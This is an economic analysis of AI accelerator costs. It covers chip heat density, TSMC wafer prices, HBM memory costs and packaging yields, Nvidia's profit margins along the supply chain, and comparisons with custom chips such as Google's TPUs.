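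Nvidia has recently increased speed per square millimeter without raising heat density. The H100 has one 814 mm² die and is rated at 700 watts, or 0.86 watts per square millimeter. From the H100 to the B300, 8-bit operations per joule rose 45% while heat density fell 20%, so speed per square millimeter rose only 16%. At the H100's heat density, a Blackwell-sized chip could do about 25% more work at the same efficiency. An owner can't get this gain just by raising the clock speed, because that lowers operations per joule.

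Heat density matters less than it may seem because the silicon is cheap. The B300's logic costs 55 cents and uses 0.69 watts per square millimeter, which works out to about 80 cents per watt. With the capital recovery factor of 0.24, that is 19 cents a year, compared with about $4.20 a year in power-related costs for the same watt. At production cost, designers could afford to use much more silicon per watt if that saved energy, although larger packages would also cost more.

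Reductions in the production cost of a given speed have depended on energy efficiency. Epoch AI estimates that the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, costs $3,480 to make. The B200 costs 1.8 times as much and does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, so the production cost per unit of speed fell by 19%. But the B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and the H200 at 700, so the production cost per watt rose 29%, from about $5.00 to $6.40. If operations per joule had stayed the same, the B200 would have cost more to make than the H200 for a given speed. Part of the increase in cost per watt comes from Blackwell's early packaging failures, but even without them, the B200 would cost $5.40 per watt to make.

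### Why wafers have become more expensive

The best-known public account of wafer prices is a 2020 model by Saif Khan and Alexander Mann of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. They estimated what TSMC charged per wafer at each node, or generation of its manufacturing process, and what a large chip with a fixed number of transistors would cost at each node. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives the number of chips per wafer.

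| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Investment per wafer of yearly capacity | $11,220 | $13,169 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
| Wafer price in 2020 | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Chips per wafer | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

For many years, the savings from shrinking transistors more than offset the rising price of wafers. Wafer prices rose little between the 90 nm and 20 nm nodes, as TechPowerUp notes in its summary of the same estimates, and then climbed steeply. From 7 nm to 5 nm, they rose so much that the price of a chip stopped falling. In Khan and Mann's model, much of the increase comes from equipment. A machine for extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns, costs about $120 million, and a 5 nm wafer may need up to 14 layers printed this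 way.

Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, argues that Khan and Mann's model puts the 5 nm wafer price too high and the 90 nm price too low. Jones sells a competing cost model, but his objections are specific. He objects that Khan and Mann assume equipment makes up about a quarter of the wafer price at every node, when the actual share varies. He also objects that they write off equipment by 25% a year, while TSMC writes off equipment in equal parts over five years and buildings over ten.

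These assumptions exaggerate the rise in prices. In the model, most of the equipment for 16/12 nm wafers had been written off by 2020, and the wafer price is four times the yearly write-off, so those wafers look very cheap beside 5 nm ones. If we priced every node as though its factory were new, the wafer price would rise by only 49% from 16/12 nm to 5 nm, in line with the investment, and the price of a chip would fall by about three quarters. Jones disputes the investment figures as well, so this correction is rough, but it suggests that smaller transistors were still making silicon much cheaper per transistor when the 5 nm node arrived.

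TSMC doesn't publish its current prices either, so the next table gives the cost of a pair of 800 mm² dies at a 60% yield, calculated from reported prices. A new process would probably start with a lower yield.

| Process | Reported wafer price | Two working 800 mm² dies |
|---|---|---|
| B200's process (5 nm family) | $17,000 | $890 |
| 3 nm, lower reports | $20,000 | $1,040 |
| 3 nm, higher reports | $25,000–27,000 | $1,300–1,410 |
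| 2 nm | $30,000 | $1,560 |
| A16, the node after 2 nm | $45,000 | $2,340 |

Epoch AI uses $20,000 as its median for 3 nm. The higher 3 nm price and the 2 nm price come from supply-chain reports relayed by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. The A16 price is a rumor reported in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*.

Prices have also risen for existing processes. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* puts TSMC's increases for the second half of 2026 at roughly 5% to 10%. TSMC reportedly plans another 5% to 10% for 2027, plus a premium of 10% to 15% for customers who want more capacity than they originally ordered (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*). The increases partly reflect strong demand. Newer chips also need more fabrication steps and costlier materials (Fortune,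 2026), and TrendForce points to TSMC's expensive new factories in Arizona.

None of this changes the cost of an accelerator much. A 10% rise in the wafer price adds about $110, or less than 2%, to the cost of making a B200, counting the dies lost in packaging. But if a new node no longer improved operations per joule, designers would have little reason to pay for it. They would get more transistors per square millimeter, but could use them only by removing more heat. Accelerators might then stay on one process for many years.

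### Why memory dominates

Memory's share of spending on accelerator components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The figures cover chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 | Widest range, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% | 54–73% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% | 9–22% |
| Logic | 14% | 13% | 9–19% |
| Auxiliary parts | 15% | 10% | 7–12% |

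The widest range for memory's share of the cost assumes that memory's cost is at one extreme while every other component's is at the opposite extreme, which is unlikely. When only memory's cost varies, its share ranges from 60% to 67%. These shares are higher than the 45% given above for the B200 because they count memory lost in failed packages as memory, and because some chips carry more memory than the B200.

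The rise is mainly due to designers putting more memory on each chip. The H100 has 80 gigabytes, the H200 141, the B200 192 and the B300 288. Some of this increase keeps pace with faster arithmetic. The H100 has about 40 gigabytes for each 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, and the B200 has 43. But the B300 has 64, because Nvidia added 50% more memory without raising the 8-bit speed. Memory accounted for about $20 billion of the roughly $30 billion increase in component spending between 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

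HBM is also difficult to make. Manufacturers stack several dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, and connect them with wires that run vertically through the silicon. HBM uses three to four times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same capacity, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026). In May 2024, TrendForce put the yield of the vertical wiring step at only 40% to 60% for HBM3e, the type in Blackwell chips. In *HBM4 Raises the Bar on Manufacturing Complexity, Premium Expected to Exceed 30%* (2025), TrendForce expected the next generation to cost even more because its extra data connections need larger dies and some makers put a logic chip at the base of each stack.

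Memory prices can change much faster than the cost of making memory. Sean reports that TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise from $1.67 per gigabit in 2026 to $3.70 in 2027, or from about $13 to $30 per gigabyte, because of a shortage. At $30 per gigabyte, the same B200 would cost about $9,900 to make, compared with the $6,400 estimated from lower, pre-shortage prices.

### What better engineering could save

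**Fewer failed packages.** Raising the packaging yield from 79% to 95% would save about $800 per chip in wasted dies and memory. It would also spread the packaging cost over more good chips, saving perhaps another $190. A 95% yield is realistic, since Epoch AI gives yields of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, an older and simpler version of this packaging that TSMC uses for the H100 and Google's chips. Nvidia may already be getting some of this saving.

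**Smaller dies joined together.** Lithography machines can't print a die larger than about 858 mm², according to *CATCH* (2025), a tool for estimating chip costs. The B200 exceeds this area by joining two dies, and designers could divide the same silicon into more, smaller dies. Each defect would then ruin less silicon, and less of the wafer's edge would be wasted. Throughout the table, the total area is fixed at 1,600 mm² and the defect density at the level that gives the B200's dies a 60% yield.

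| Dies in each chip | Dies per wafer | Yield | Cost of all the working dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 800 mm² | 64 | 60% | $890 |
| 4 of 400 mm² | 143 | 77% | $610 |
| 8 of 200 mm² | 306 | 88% | $500 |
| 16 of 100 mm² | 640 | 94% | $450 |

Dividing the silicon into four dies instead of two saves about $270, or $340 including the dies lost in failed packages. Each further division saves less. *Monad* (2023) found the same pattern in two AI accelerators. Dividing Google's TPU, a large chip, reduced costs noticeably. Dividing the other, a small chip, saved almost nothing on silicon and added the cost of joining the pieces.

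Every extra joint can also fail, and a failure wastes the memory along with the dies. If using four dies lowered the packaging yield from 79% to 73%, the whole saving would disappear. The dies must also exchange data, and the circuits for this take up area and use energy that the table doesn't include. Dividing the silicon further therefore makes sense only once packaging is very reliable.

**Cheaper packaging.** CoWoS puts the dies and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very dense wiring. Epoch AI's prices of $12,000 to $17,000 per packaging wafer work out to 17 to 24 cents per square millimeter. *Gemini* (2023), a chip design tool unrelated to Google's AI model, puts a plain organic substrate at half a cent per square millimeter. The gap overstates the possible saving because the CoWoS price includes attaching the dies, and plain substrates can't hold enough wires to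 connect HBM at full speed.

A more promising option is to build the packages on rectangular panels, because large rectangular packages fit badly on a round wafer. If each package takes up 55 by 55 millimeters, a 300-millimeter wafer has room for 15 to 17, depending on how much of the edge is usable, while a 310-millimeter square panel has room for 25. If processing a panel cost the same as processing a wafer, packaging would be about 36% cheaper, saving $400 per B200. In May 2026, the packaging company ASE announced a 310-millimeter panel line for AI chips, according to SemiMedia. Whether panels can match the yield of wafers will matter more than the extra room, since a failed package wastes several thousand dollars of parts.

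**Cutting the B200's memory by a third** would save about $1,200, more than any of the other changes. Nvidia is considering a similar change to Rubin Ultra, a planned accelerator. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reports that the original design used stacks of 12 memory dies and that Nvidia has been evaluating stacks of eight as well. Samsung and SK Hynix aim to begin shipping eight-layer stacks to Nvidia in volume in the second quarter of 2027, according to Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (2026). Shorter stacks should also be easier to make. If each added layer succeeded 98% of the time, 85% of eight-layer stacks would work, compared with 78% of 12-layer stacks.

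Industry contacts told the investment bank Cantor that Nvidia prefers the shorter stacks because memory is scarce and it wants to keep shipping about 15 million GPUs, according to *HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다* (박, 2026). Its preference therefore doesn't mean that accelerators have more memory than they need. A stack with fewer layers can keep the same data connections, so the chip may still read its memory just as fast. But the stack holds less, so large models have to spread over more chips or serve fewer users at once.

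Even a small loss of performance would cancel the saving. A 1,000-watt accelerator costs its owner about $14,800 a year, including everything around it. If Nvidia passed on the full $1,200 saving, the owner would save about $290 a year, or 2%, so the smaller memory would be worthwhile only if it slowed the chip's work by less than 2%. Some training jobs might meet this condition because they reuse each piece of data many times. Text generation is less likely to, because the arithmetic units often wait for memory already.

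Replacing high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with ordinary DRAM could make an accelerator cheaper. HBM3e used to cost four to five times as much as the DDR5 in ordinary servers (TrendForce, 2025). In 2025, Samsung's revenue from ordinary DRAM was $0.36 per gigabit and SK Hynix's was $0.40, or about $3 per gigabyte (S&P Global, 2026). At that price, 192 gigabytes would cost around $600, instead of $2,900 for HBM.

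The difficulty with cheaper memory is its speed. *Gemini* assumes that a die of GDDR6, the memory used in gaming graphics cards, costs $3.50 and supplies 32 gigabytes per second. The B200 reads about 8,000 gigabytes per second from its HBM, so it would need 250 such dies, costing only $875 in total. But there is no practical way to place and wire 250 memory chips around one processor, and sending the data over longer wires would use more energy. Cheaper memory is more useful as a second tier, for data that the chip needs less often.

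HBM's price premium over conventional DRAM has also disappeared for now. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* reports that the two sell at close to the same price because conventional DRAM is scarce as well. That is unlikely to last in a normal market, because HBM uses three to four times as many wafers for the same capacity. Manufacturers would eventually have to charge at least three times as much for it to earn the same revenue per wafer.

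The next table shows the estimated savings from the main changes on a B200 at the original memory price. The savings overlap and can't be added together, so the last two rows show a recalculated total cost.

| Change | Production cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6,400 | – |
| Packaging yield of 95% | $5,400 | 16% |
| Four dies instead of two | $6,100 | 5% |
| Panels instead of round wafers for packaging | $6,000 | 6% |
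| A third less memory | $5,200 | 19% |
| The first three changes together | $4,800 | 25% |
| All four changes together | $3,800 | 41% |

The 25% saving is probably achievable without making the chip slower, but it requires a difficult combination of more joints, a new packaging format and fewer failures. The 41% saving depends on workloads that can run with less memory. Doubling the heat density would halve the silicon needed and save about 9% on its own, but it would save much less after the other changes because they would already have made the silicon cheaper.

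These savings are small for a data center's owner unless chip sellers also reduce their profits. At a recovery factor of 0.24, the B200's whole production cost comes to about $1,540 a year, a tenth of the $14,800 yearly cost of the accelerator and everything around it. If Nvidia passed on the full 41% saving dollar for dollar, the owner's yearly bill would fall by about 4%.

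## How much of the price is profit?

Nvidia makes a gross profit of about $23,600, or 79%, on a B200 that it sells for $30,000. Without that profit, computation would be only about 1.6 times cheaper for a data center's owner, because the B200 accounts for half of the owner's yearly cost.

### From wafer to cloud customer

B200 prices vary because Nvidia prefers to sell whole systems, as Huang, then its chief executive, said in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000*. The bottom of the $30,000 to $40,000 range fits Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site best. Servers there make up 60% of the $14,800 yearly cost per accelerator, which corresponds to a server price of about $37,000 per accelerator. A $40,000 module alone would exceed that price, which also has to cover CPUs, boards and cooling.

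TSMC receives about $2,200 of Nvidia's $6,400 production cost, for the dies and packaging. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 (박, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*, 2026). The margin had slipped from the previous quarter because TSMC was shipping more chips from its new 2 nm process, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026).

The memory makers receive about $3,700, counting the memory lost in failed packages. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier of HBM, had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026. The growth rates in the same report imply a margin of about 47% a year earlier, which better matches the B200's memory price of $15 per gigabyte.

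| Who earns it | Revenue per B200 | Margin | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $2,200 | 66% (gross) | $1,500 |
| Memory makers | $3,700 | 47% (operating) | $1,700 |
| Nvidia | $30,000 | 79% (gross) | $23,600 |
| Server builder | $37,000 | about 6% (gross) | $2,200 |
| Cloud company | $24,700 a year | 40% (assumed) | $9,900 a year |

The margins for TSMC, memory and servers are company-wide, so the profit figures for this chip are rough estimates. The server builder's 6% is typical of Foxconn, the largest electronics assembler, which also makes phones. Server builders currently have little bargaining power. Manufacturing Dive describes Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise competing for scarce semiconductors and making customers wait longer for AI servers.

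The cloud company's profit may be the largest. If it keeps 40% of the rental price, as Epoch AI's 2023 study assumed, it earns more in two and a half years than Nvidia earned on the module, provided customers rent the chip the whole time. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Huang called renting out GPU hours "insanely profitable". Nvidia has begun to take part of this profit. It guarantees some smaller cloud companies a minimum revenue, which helps them borrow, and in exchange receives a share of their rental income above that minimum.

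Cloud profit comes on top of the total cost of ownership, so removing it wouldn't change an owner's FLOP per dollar. But a company that rents could then get up to 1.7 times as much computation for its money (1 ÷ 0.6).

### Why Nvidia's reported margin is lower

Nvidia's gross margin for the whole company was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Nvidia, about four points below the figure for a B200 module. The gap is easy to explain. Nvidia mostly sells systems, which include parts that it buys from other companies and resells with a smaller markup. If it added just $1,550 of parts to each $30,000 module and resold them at cost, its margin would fall from 79% to 75%:

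> 23,600 ÷ (30,000 + 1,550) ≈ 0.75

Nvidia's company-wide gross margin also reflects costs unrelated to making a particular chip. Its adjusted margin fell from 75.5% in fiscal 2025 to 71.3% in fiscal 2026. About half of the fall came from a $4.5 billion charge for chips designed for China, which Nvidia could no longer sell there after the American government tightened its export rules.

Neither figure includes research costs. Nvidia's operating expenses, which cover research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion in the October quarter, or 8% of revenue. That left an operating income of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia spent more than $10 billion developing its recent GPU designs. This is a little over $2,000 per chip, or about 7% of the price, when spread over the 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to ship.

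### What the profit is worth to a buyer

Let s be a component's share of total cost, and m the share of the component's price that disappears when its seller gives up its profit. Then:

> fall in total cost = s × m
>
> gain in FLOP per dollar = 1 ÷ (1 − s × m)

A $30,000 module costs its owner $7,200 a year, which is 49% of the total yearly cost of $14,800. Removing a 79% margin on the module would cut that total by 38% and raise FLOP per dollar by a factor of 1.6. Even a free module would raise it by a factor of less than 2. Removing the profits of TSMC and the memory makers would matter much less, since they total $3,200 per chip, or about 5% of the owner's yearly cost.

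Nvidia also profits from CPUs, switches and cables, so counting only the module understates its share of the cost. On its August 2026 call, Nvidia put its potential revenue from a one-gigawatt data center at $18 billion with the H100's generation, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. It put the total investment for the latest sites at about $60 billion, so its share would be up to 67%. Bernstein's total is much lower, at $39.5 billion, but racks make up a similar share of it (68%). If Nvidia's share (s) is 67% and its gross margin (m) is 75%, removing its gross profit would halve the up-front cost.

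Some online discussions of AI scaling put avoidable chip margins higher, at up to 60% of the cost of a training system. Removing a 60% margin would give 2.5 times as much computation per dollar, equal to 2.7 years of progress at 1.4 times a year (ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1.4). The estimate starts from a cluster of 100,000 H100s that costs about $49,000 per chip: $34,000 for the server, $10,000 for networking, and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power. If 90% of the server's price were margin, removing it would save 62% of the total.

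Two of these assumptions seem to overstate profit's share. The 90% applies to the entire server, but much of the server comes from companies with ordinary margins. An analyst cited by Tom's Hardware estimates that an H100 costs about $3,100 to make. It sold for about $26,000 in 2025, so the profit on the chip is $22,900, or 47% of the $49,000 total. The estimate for buildings and power is also low. An H100 and its share of the server and network would need about $17,000 of facilities at Epoch AI's figure of $14 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. That raises the total to $61,000 per chip and lowers the share that is profit on the chip to 38%.

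| Basis | s | m | Fall in cost | Gain in FLOP per dollar | Years of progress at 1.4× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online estimate, H100 cluster, up-front | 69% | 90% | 62% (rounded to 60%) | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| H100 alone, with higher building costs, up-front | 43% | 88% | 38% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| B200 alone, yearly | 49% | 79% | 38% | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Everything Nvidia could sell to a Vera Rubin site, up-front | 67% | 75% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.1 |

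Nvidia's gross profit is at most 60% of total cost, and 40% to 50% is a better estimate. To reach 60% at a Vera Rubin site, Nvidia would need a gross margin of 90%.

### How much profit has to remain

No company could sell accelerators at production cost for long, because it also has to pay for research and give its investors a return. For Nvidia, both are small compared with its present profit. Its operating expenses, which include research, are 8% of revenue. In August 2026, Nvidia held $32 billion of inventory, and its customers took 60 days on average to pay, which tied up roughly another $63 billion. A 10% annual return on that $95 billion would take about another 2% of revenue.

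Together these come to about $3,000 per B200. Nvidia could therefore charge $9,400 instead of $30,000 and still cover production, research and its cost of capital, with a gross margin of 32%. This assumes that Nvidia keeps selling at its current high volume and never has to recover the cost of a failed chip generation.

Competition might not bring the price down that far, because competitors would each have to pay for their own research. Suppose four companies each spent as much as Nvidia does now and shared today's sales equally. Their operating expenses would be about $9,500 per chip, and they would have to charge around $16,500, a gross margin of 61%. Real rivals would probably spend less, and part of Nvidia's budget goes to gaming, cars and other products. Still, a fairly high gross margin doesn't by itself show that a market lacks competition.

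TSMC and the memory makers need a larger share of their profit than Nvidia does, because they have to build factories. TSMC's operating margin was 58.7% after depreciation on its existing equipment, so it probably has room to charge less, but its entire profit on a B200 is only $1,500.

### Why buyers pay these prices

**Supply is short.** In August 2026, Nvidia said its customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in the next fiscal year, but it expected growth of only about 70% because it couldn't get enough components. It expected the shortage to last at least until early 2028. While Nvidia can sell every chip it can make, cutting its price wouldn't let it sell more. If it did cut the price, cloud companies could keep charging the same rent and take the difference as profit.

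**Nvidia's chips are faster, so they also get more work out of the rest of the data center.** The owner of a B200 pays $7,200 a year for the module and $7,600 for everything else. If a rival's chip used as much power but did 30% less work, the chip and everything around it would have to cost 30% less, or $10,360 a year, to match the B200's cost per operation. That leaves $2,760 a year for the chip, which means a purchase price of $11,500, 62% less than the B200's. A chip that runs at half the speed couldn't compete even if it were free.

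*Nvidia B100, B200, GB200* (Patel, Xie and Tseng, 2024) put the H100's gross margin above 85% in early 2024 and pointed to Nvidia's lead in performance and total cost. That lead might weaken if chips stopped becoming more energy-efficient. If every designer reached the same limit on operations per joule, rivals could catch up on work done per watt, and Nvidia would have to rely more on its other advantages.

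**Software and networking make Nvidia's systems hard to replace.** Developers have written AI programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since 2007, and moving them to another chip takes time. Nvidia also sells the links that join 72 GPUs into one machine and the networks that connect those machines. Big cloud companies can combine parts from several suppliers or design their own chips, but most smaller customers can't. Smaller cloud companies, industry and other enterprises accounted for $47.5 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Because many companies can use the same chips, an owner whose customer goes bankrupt can rent them to someone else. Nvidia argues that this makes its chips easier to finance.

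### Will the margins last?

If scarcity is the main cause of high margins, they should fall once supply catches up. Memory shows most clearly how quickly scarcity can change profits. At $15 per gigabyte and a margin of 47%, memory costs about $8 per gigabyte to make. At the $30 that TrendForce expects for 2027 and a margin of 80%, it would cost about $6 to make. This comparison is crude because the margins cover all of SK Hynix's products, but it suggests that the price is doubling with little or no increase in production costs. At $30, the memory makers would earn about $5,800 on each B200 instead of $1,700.

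Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, mainly because of higher memory prices. Its profit had already fallen as a share of each chip's price, from more than 85% on the H100 to about 79% on the B200.

The memory industry's history also shows that such profits can disappear. SK Hynix had an operating margin of about 52% in 2018 and an operating loss equal to 24% of its revenue in 2023, according to its annual results. The same three companies dominated the market in both years, so concentration alone didn't protect their profits. Their products are nearly interchangeable, and each company had built factories that it needed to keep busy when demand fell.

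Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, sees long contracts and limited supply replacing this cycle for now. SK Hynix has signed long-term agreements with 14 large customers, which cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and it expects the shortage to continue through 2030. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. This money should help pay for new capacity, but fixed contracts could delay the fall in prices when that capacity arrives.

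Nvidia's margins are more likely to last than memory makers', because its products are much harder to swap for a competitor's. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* gives a gross margin of 73.0% for the quarter that ended in January 2025. By October 2026, revenue had almost tripled and the margin was slightly higher, so making many more chips has not been enough to lower it.

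Nvidia's response to the memory shortage supports the same conclusion. It has arranged price increases that should bring its margin back to 72–73% in the next fiscal year. If a product that sells for $100 went from costing $25 to make to costing $28.50, and Nvidia raised the price by the same $3.50, its margin would fall from 75% to 72.5%. To keep that margin after a larger cost increase, Nvidia would have to raise the price by more than the cost rose. With memory at $30 per gigabyte, the cost of making a B200 would rise by 55%, compared with 14% in this example. A change in products could account for some of the difference, because Vera Rubin systems sell for more. But Nvidia evidently expects to raise its prices by much more than its costs increase.

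A dominant chip designer can keep high margins for years and then lose them, as Intel did. Its gross margin stayed near 60% for most of the 2010s, when it made the great majority of PC and server processors. Customers stayed with Intel because their software was written for its chips. By 2024, the margin had fallen to 33%. Intel had fallen behind in manufacturing, while its rival AMD designed processors that ran the same software and had TSMC make them. Customers gained less than the fall in Intel's margin suggests, because part of it came from expensive new factories and idle capacity, and AMD had a gross margin of 49% in 2024.

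The next table shows what various gross margins would mean for a B200 that still costs $6,400 to make.

| Gross margin | Price | Fall in owner's yearly cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79%, as now | $30,000 | – | 1.0 |
| 60%, like Intel in the 2010s | $16,000 | 23% | 1.3 |
| 50%, like AMD in 2024 | $12,800 | 28% | 1.4 |
| 32%, enough for research and capital | $9,400 | 33% | 1.5 |
| None | $6,400 | 38% | 1.6 |

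If Nvidia supplied all the site's servers and networks at its company-wide margin, the gain would still be about 1.3 times if that margin fell to 60%, and 1.7 times if it fell to 32%. A gain of 1.3 times seems a reasonable guess for the years after the shortage ends, if Nvidia keeps its lead in software and systems. A gain of 1.5 times or more would probably require several strong competitors over a long plateau.

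### What lower margins leave unchanged

A B200 sold for $9,400 uses as much silicon, memory, factory time and electricity as one sold for $30,000. The buyer keeps the difference instead of paying it to Nvidia. In the October quarter, Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks, three times its operating expenses. Unlike a price cut, a better packaging yield saves dies and memory that can go into other chips.

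While components are scarce, lower chip prices wouldn't immediately add to the world's computing capacity. If Nvidia halved its prices tomorrow, an AI company with a fixed budget could afford more chips, but suppliers couldn't make more, so the company could only get them at the expense of other buyers. Capacity would grow only later, if the extra demand led suppliers to build more factories and data centers.

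Lower margins also can't keep reducing the price year after year. Cutting the margin on a B200 from 79% to 32% would lower its price by 69%, but any further large reduction would have to come from production costs. For the owner, the entire 1.5-fold gain equals about 1.2 years of progress at 1.4 times a year.

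## Do custom chips make computing cheaper?

An hour on Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU, costs Google about 44% less than an hour on Nvidia's GB200 would, although the GB200 is only slightly faster. Most of the difference is profit that Google doesn't pay to Nvidia. Custom silicon, meaning accelerators that a cloud or AI company designs for its own use, therefore saves money for a few very large companies mostly by avoiding Nvidia's margin. Everyone would get that saving if Nvidia's margin fell, so the two savings can't be added together.

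### How a company gets its own chip made

The company's engineers decide how large the accelerator's arithmetic units are, how much memory it has and how the chips connect. They usually hire a partner to help turn the design into a physical layout and arrange production. Google's main partner for TPUs is Broadcom, an American chip company. TSMC then makes the dies. OpenAI has also worked with Broadcom on its first chip, Jalapeno, and planned to start using it in late 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026).

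A company that develops custom chips with a partner avoids Nvidia's margin on accelerators and on the other parts Nvidia sells with them. It still pays the margins of TSMC, the memory makers and its partner. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, describe the margin of Broadcom, one such partner, as hefty but much lower than Nvidia's.

Google and Amazon design their own chips, but they need the same wafers, packaging and memory as Nvidia, so they face the same shortage of components, which Epoch AI dates back to 2023.

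### Purchase prices favor custom chips

The scores below compare individual chips using Epoch AI's price data, which is also the source of the 49% yearly trend. Each score is a chip's peak performance per dollar of purchase price in the last quarter of 2025, relative to an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Spending in the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.0 | $0.6 billion |
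| Nvidia GB200 | 1.8 | $15.5 billion |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | $32.0 billion |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.4 | $1.3 billion |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.9 | $1.6 billion |

Trainium2 and Ironwood's predecessor, the TPU v6e, accounted for 5% of the spending and 11% of the performance that Epoch AI tracked in that quarter. The GB300's score probably reflects its 4-bit speed, which is three times its 8-bit speed. On 8-bit work, the GB300 would score about 1.6, since it costs more than a GB200 and is no faster.

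The main problem with this comparison is that Nvidia's prices include its profit, while Google's and Amazon's are only what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. The TPU v6e has a rated speed about 7% below the H100's, so a score of 5.9 implies a price of about $4,100:

> 26,000 × 0.93 ÷ 5.9 ≈ 4,100

Pricing Nvidia's chips at production cost reverses the ranking. An H100 that costs $3,100 to make would score 8.4, and a B200 that costs $6,400 would score about 9.3. This comparison favors Nvidia, because the $4,100 Google pays includes Broadcom's profit. If half of that $4,100 were profit, the v6e would score about 12 at production cost. Even then, its score would be only about 1.3 times the B200's, and it has far less memory, with two stacks compared with the H100's five.

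Google's price also leaves out the cost of its engineers, while Nvidia's covers its research. Epoch AI's data show about $9.1 billion of spending on the v6e in 2025, which would buy 2.2 million chips at $4,100 each. Spreading a $2 billion design program over those chips would add about $900 to each and lower the score from 5.9 to 4.8. Amazon and Google add a margin when they rent out their chips, so the scores in the table don't apply to their cloud customers.

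### What outside customers pay

Google now sells TPUs to other companies, which gives a fairer price to compare with Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to buy 400,000 Ironwood chips in finished racks for about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. At Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site, servers cost about $37,000 per GB200 chip, or $42,000 with networks. Ironwood's peak speed is about 10% lower than the GB200's, so a dollar spent on it buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much peak performance:

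> 0.9 × 37,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 1.3
>
> 0.9 × 42,000 ÷ 25,000 ≈ 1.5

The advantage could be smaller at 2026 prices. Bernstein's October estimate of $2.7 million for a system of TPU v7 chips comes to $42,000 per chip if the system is one of Google's 64-chip racks. Memory had become much more expensive by then for both Nvidia and Google.

Anthropic also agreed to rent 600,000 Ironwood chips from Google's cloud, in a deal that Patel and colleagues value at $42 billion. They estimate the price at $1.60 per chip-hour, so the contract would cover about five years of continuous use. They put this price as much as 30% below the hourly cost of a GB200 and 41% below that of a GB300, which implies costs of about $2.29 and $2.71 for the Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis's 2026 figures for the hourly cost of owning those chips are lower, at $1.84 and $2.36. The rental price is still 13% and 32% below these figures,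 even though it, unlike them, includes the cloud provider's profit.

SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's own cost for an Ironwood chip at $1.03 an hour. Other companies choosing a chip can't get that price. The figure may also understate Google's economic cost. If another company would pay $1.60 for the hour, Google gives up 57 cents of profit for each hour it uses the chip itself.

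### From peak speed to finished work

All accelerators run slower than advertised, and the gap may be larger for Nvidia's chips than for Google's. Patel and colleagues report that even tests built to maximize throughput reached about 80% of the advertised peak on Nvidia's H100 generation and between 70% and 80% on Blackwell. The chips draw too much power to sustain the clock speed used to calculate that peak. Google designed TPUs mainly for its own use, so it had less reason to advertise speeds its chips couldn't sustain. In actual training, a common rule of thumb is that Nvidia's chips reach 30% of their advertised peak.

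In the same analysis, Patel and colleagues estimate that training costs Anthropic 52% less per useful operation on rented Ironwood TPUs than on a GB300. This assumes that Anthropic's engineers reach 40% of peak performance on the TPUs, against 30% on the GB300. Patel and colleagues calculate that the two chips would cost the same per useful operation if the TPUs reached 19%. At an equal 30%, the TPUs would cost 19/30 as much as the GB300, a saving of 37%. The remaining 15 percentage points depend on Anthropic using its TPUs better than a typical owner uses Nvidia's chips.

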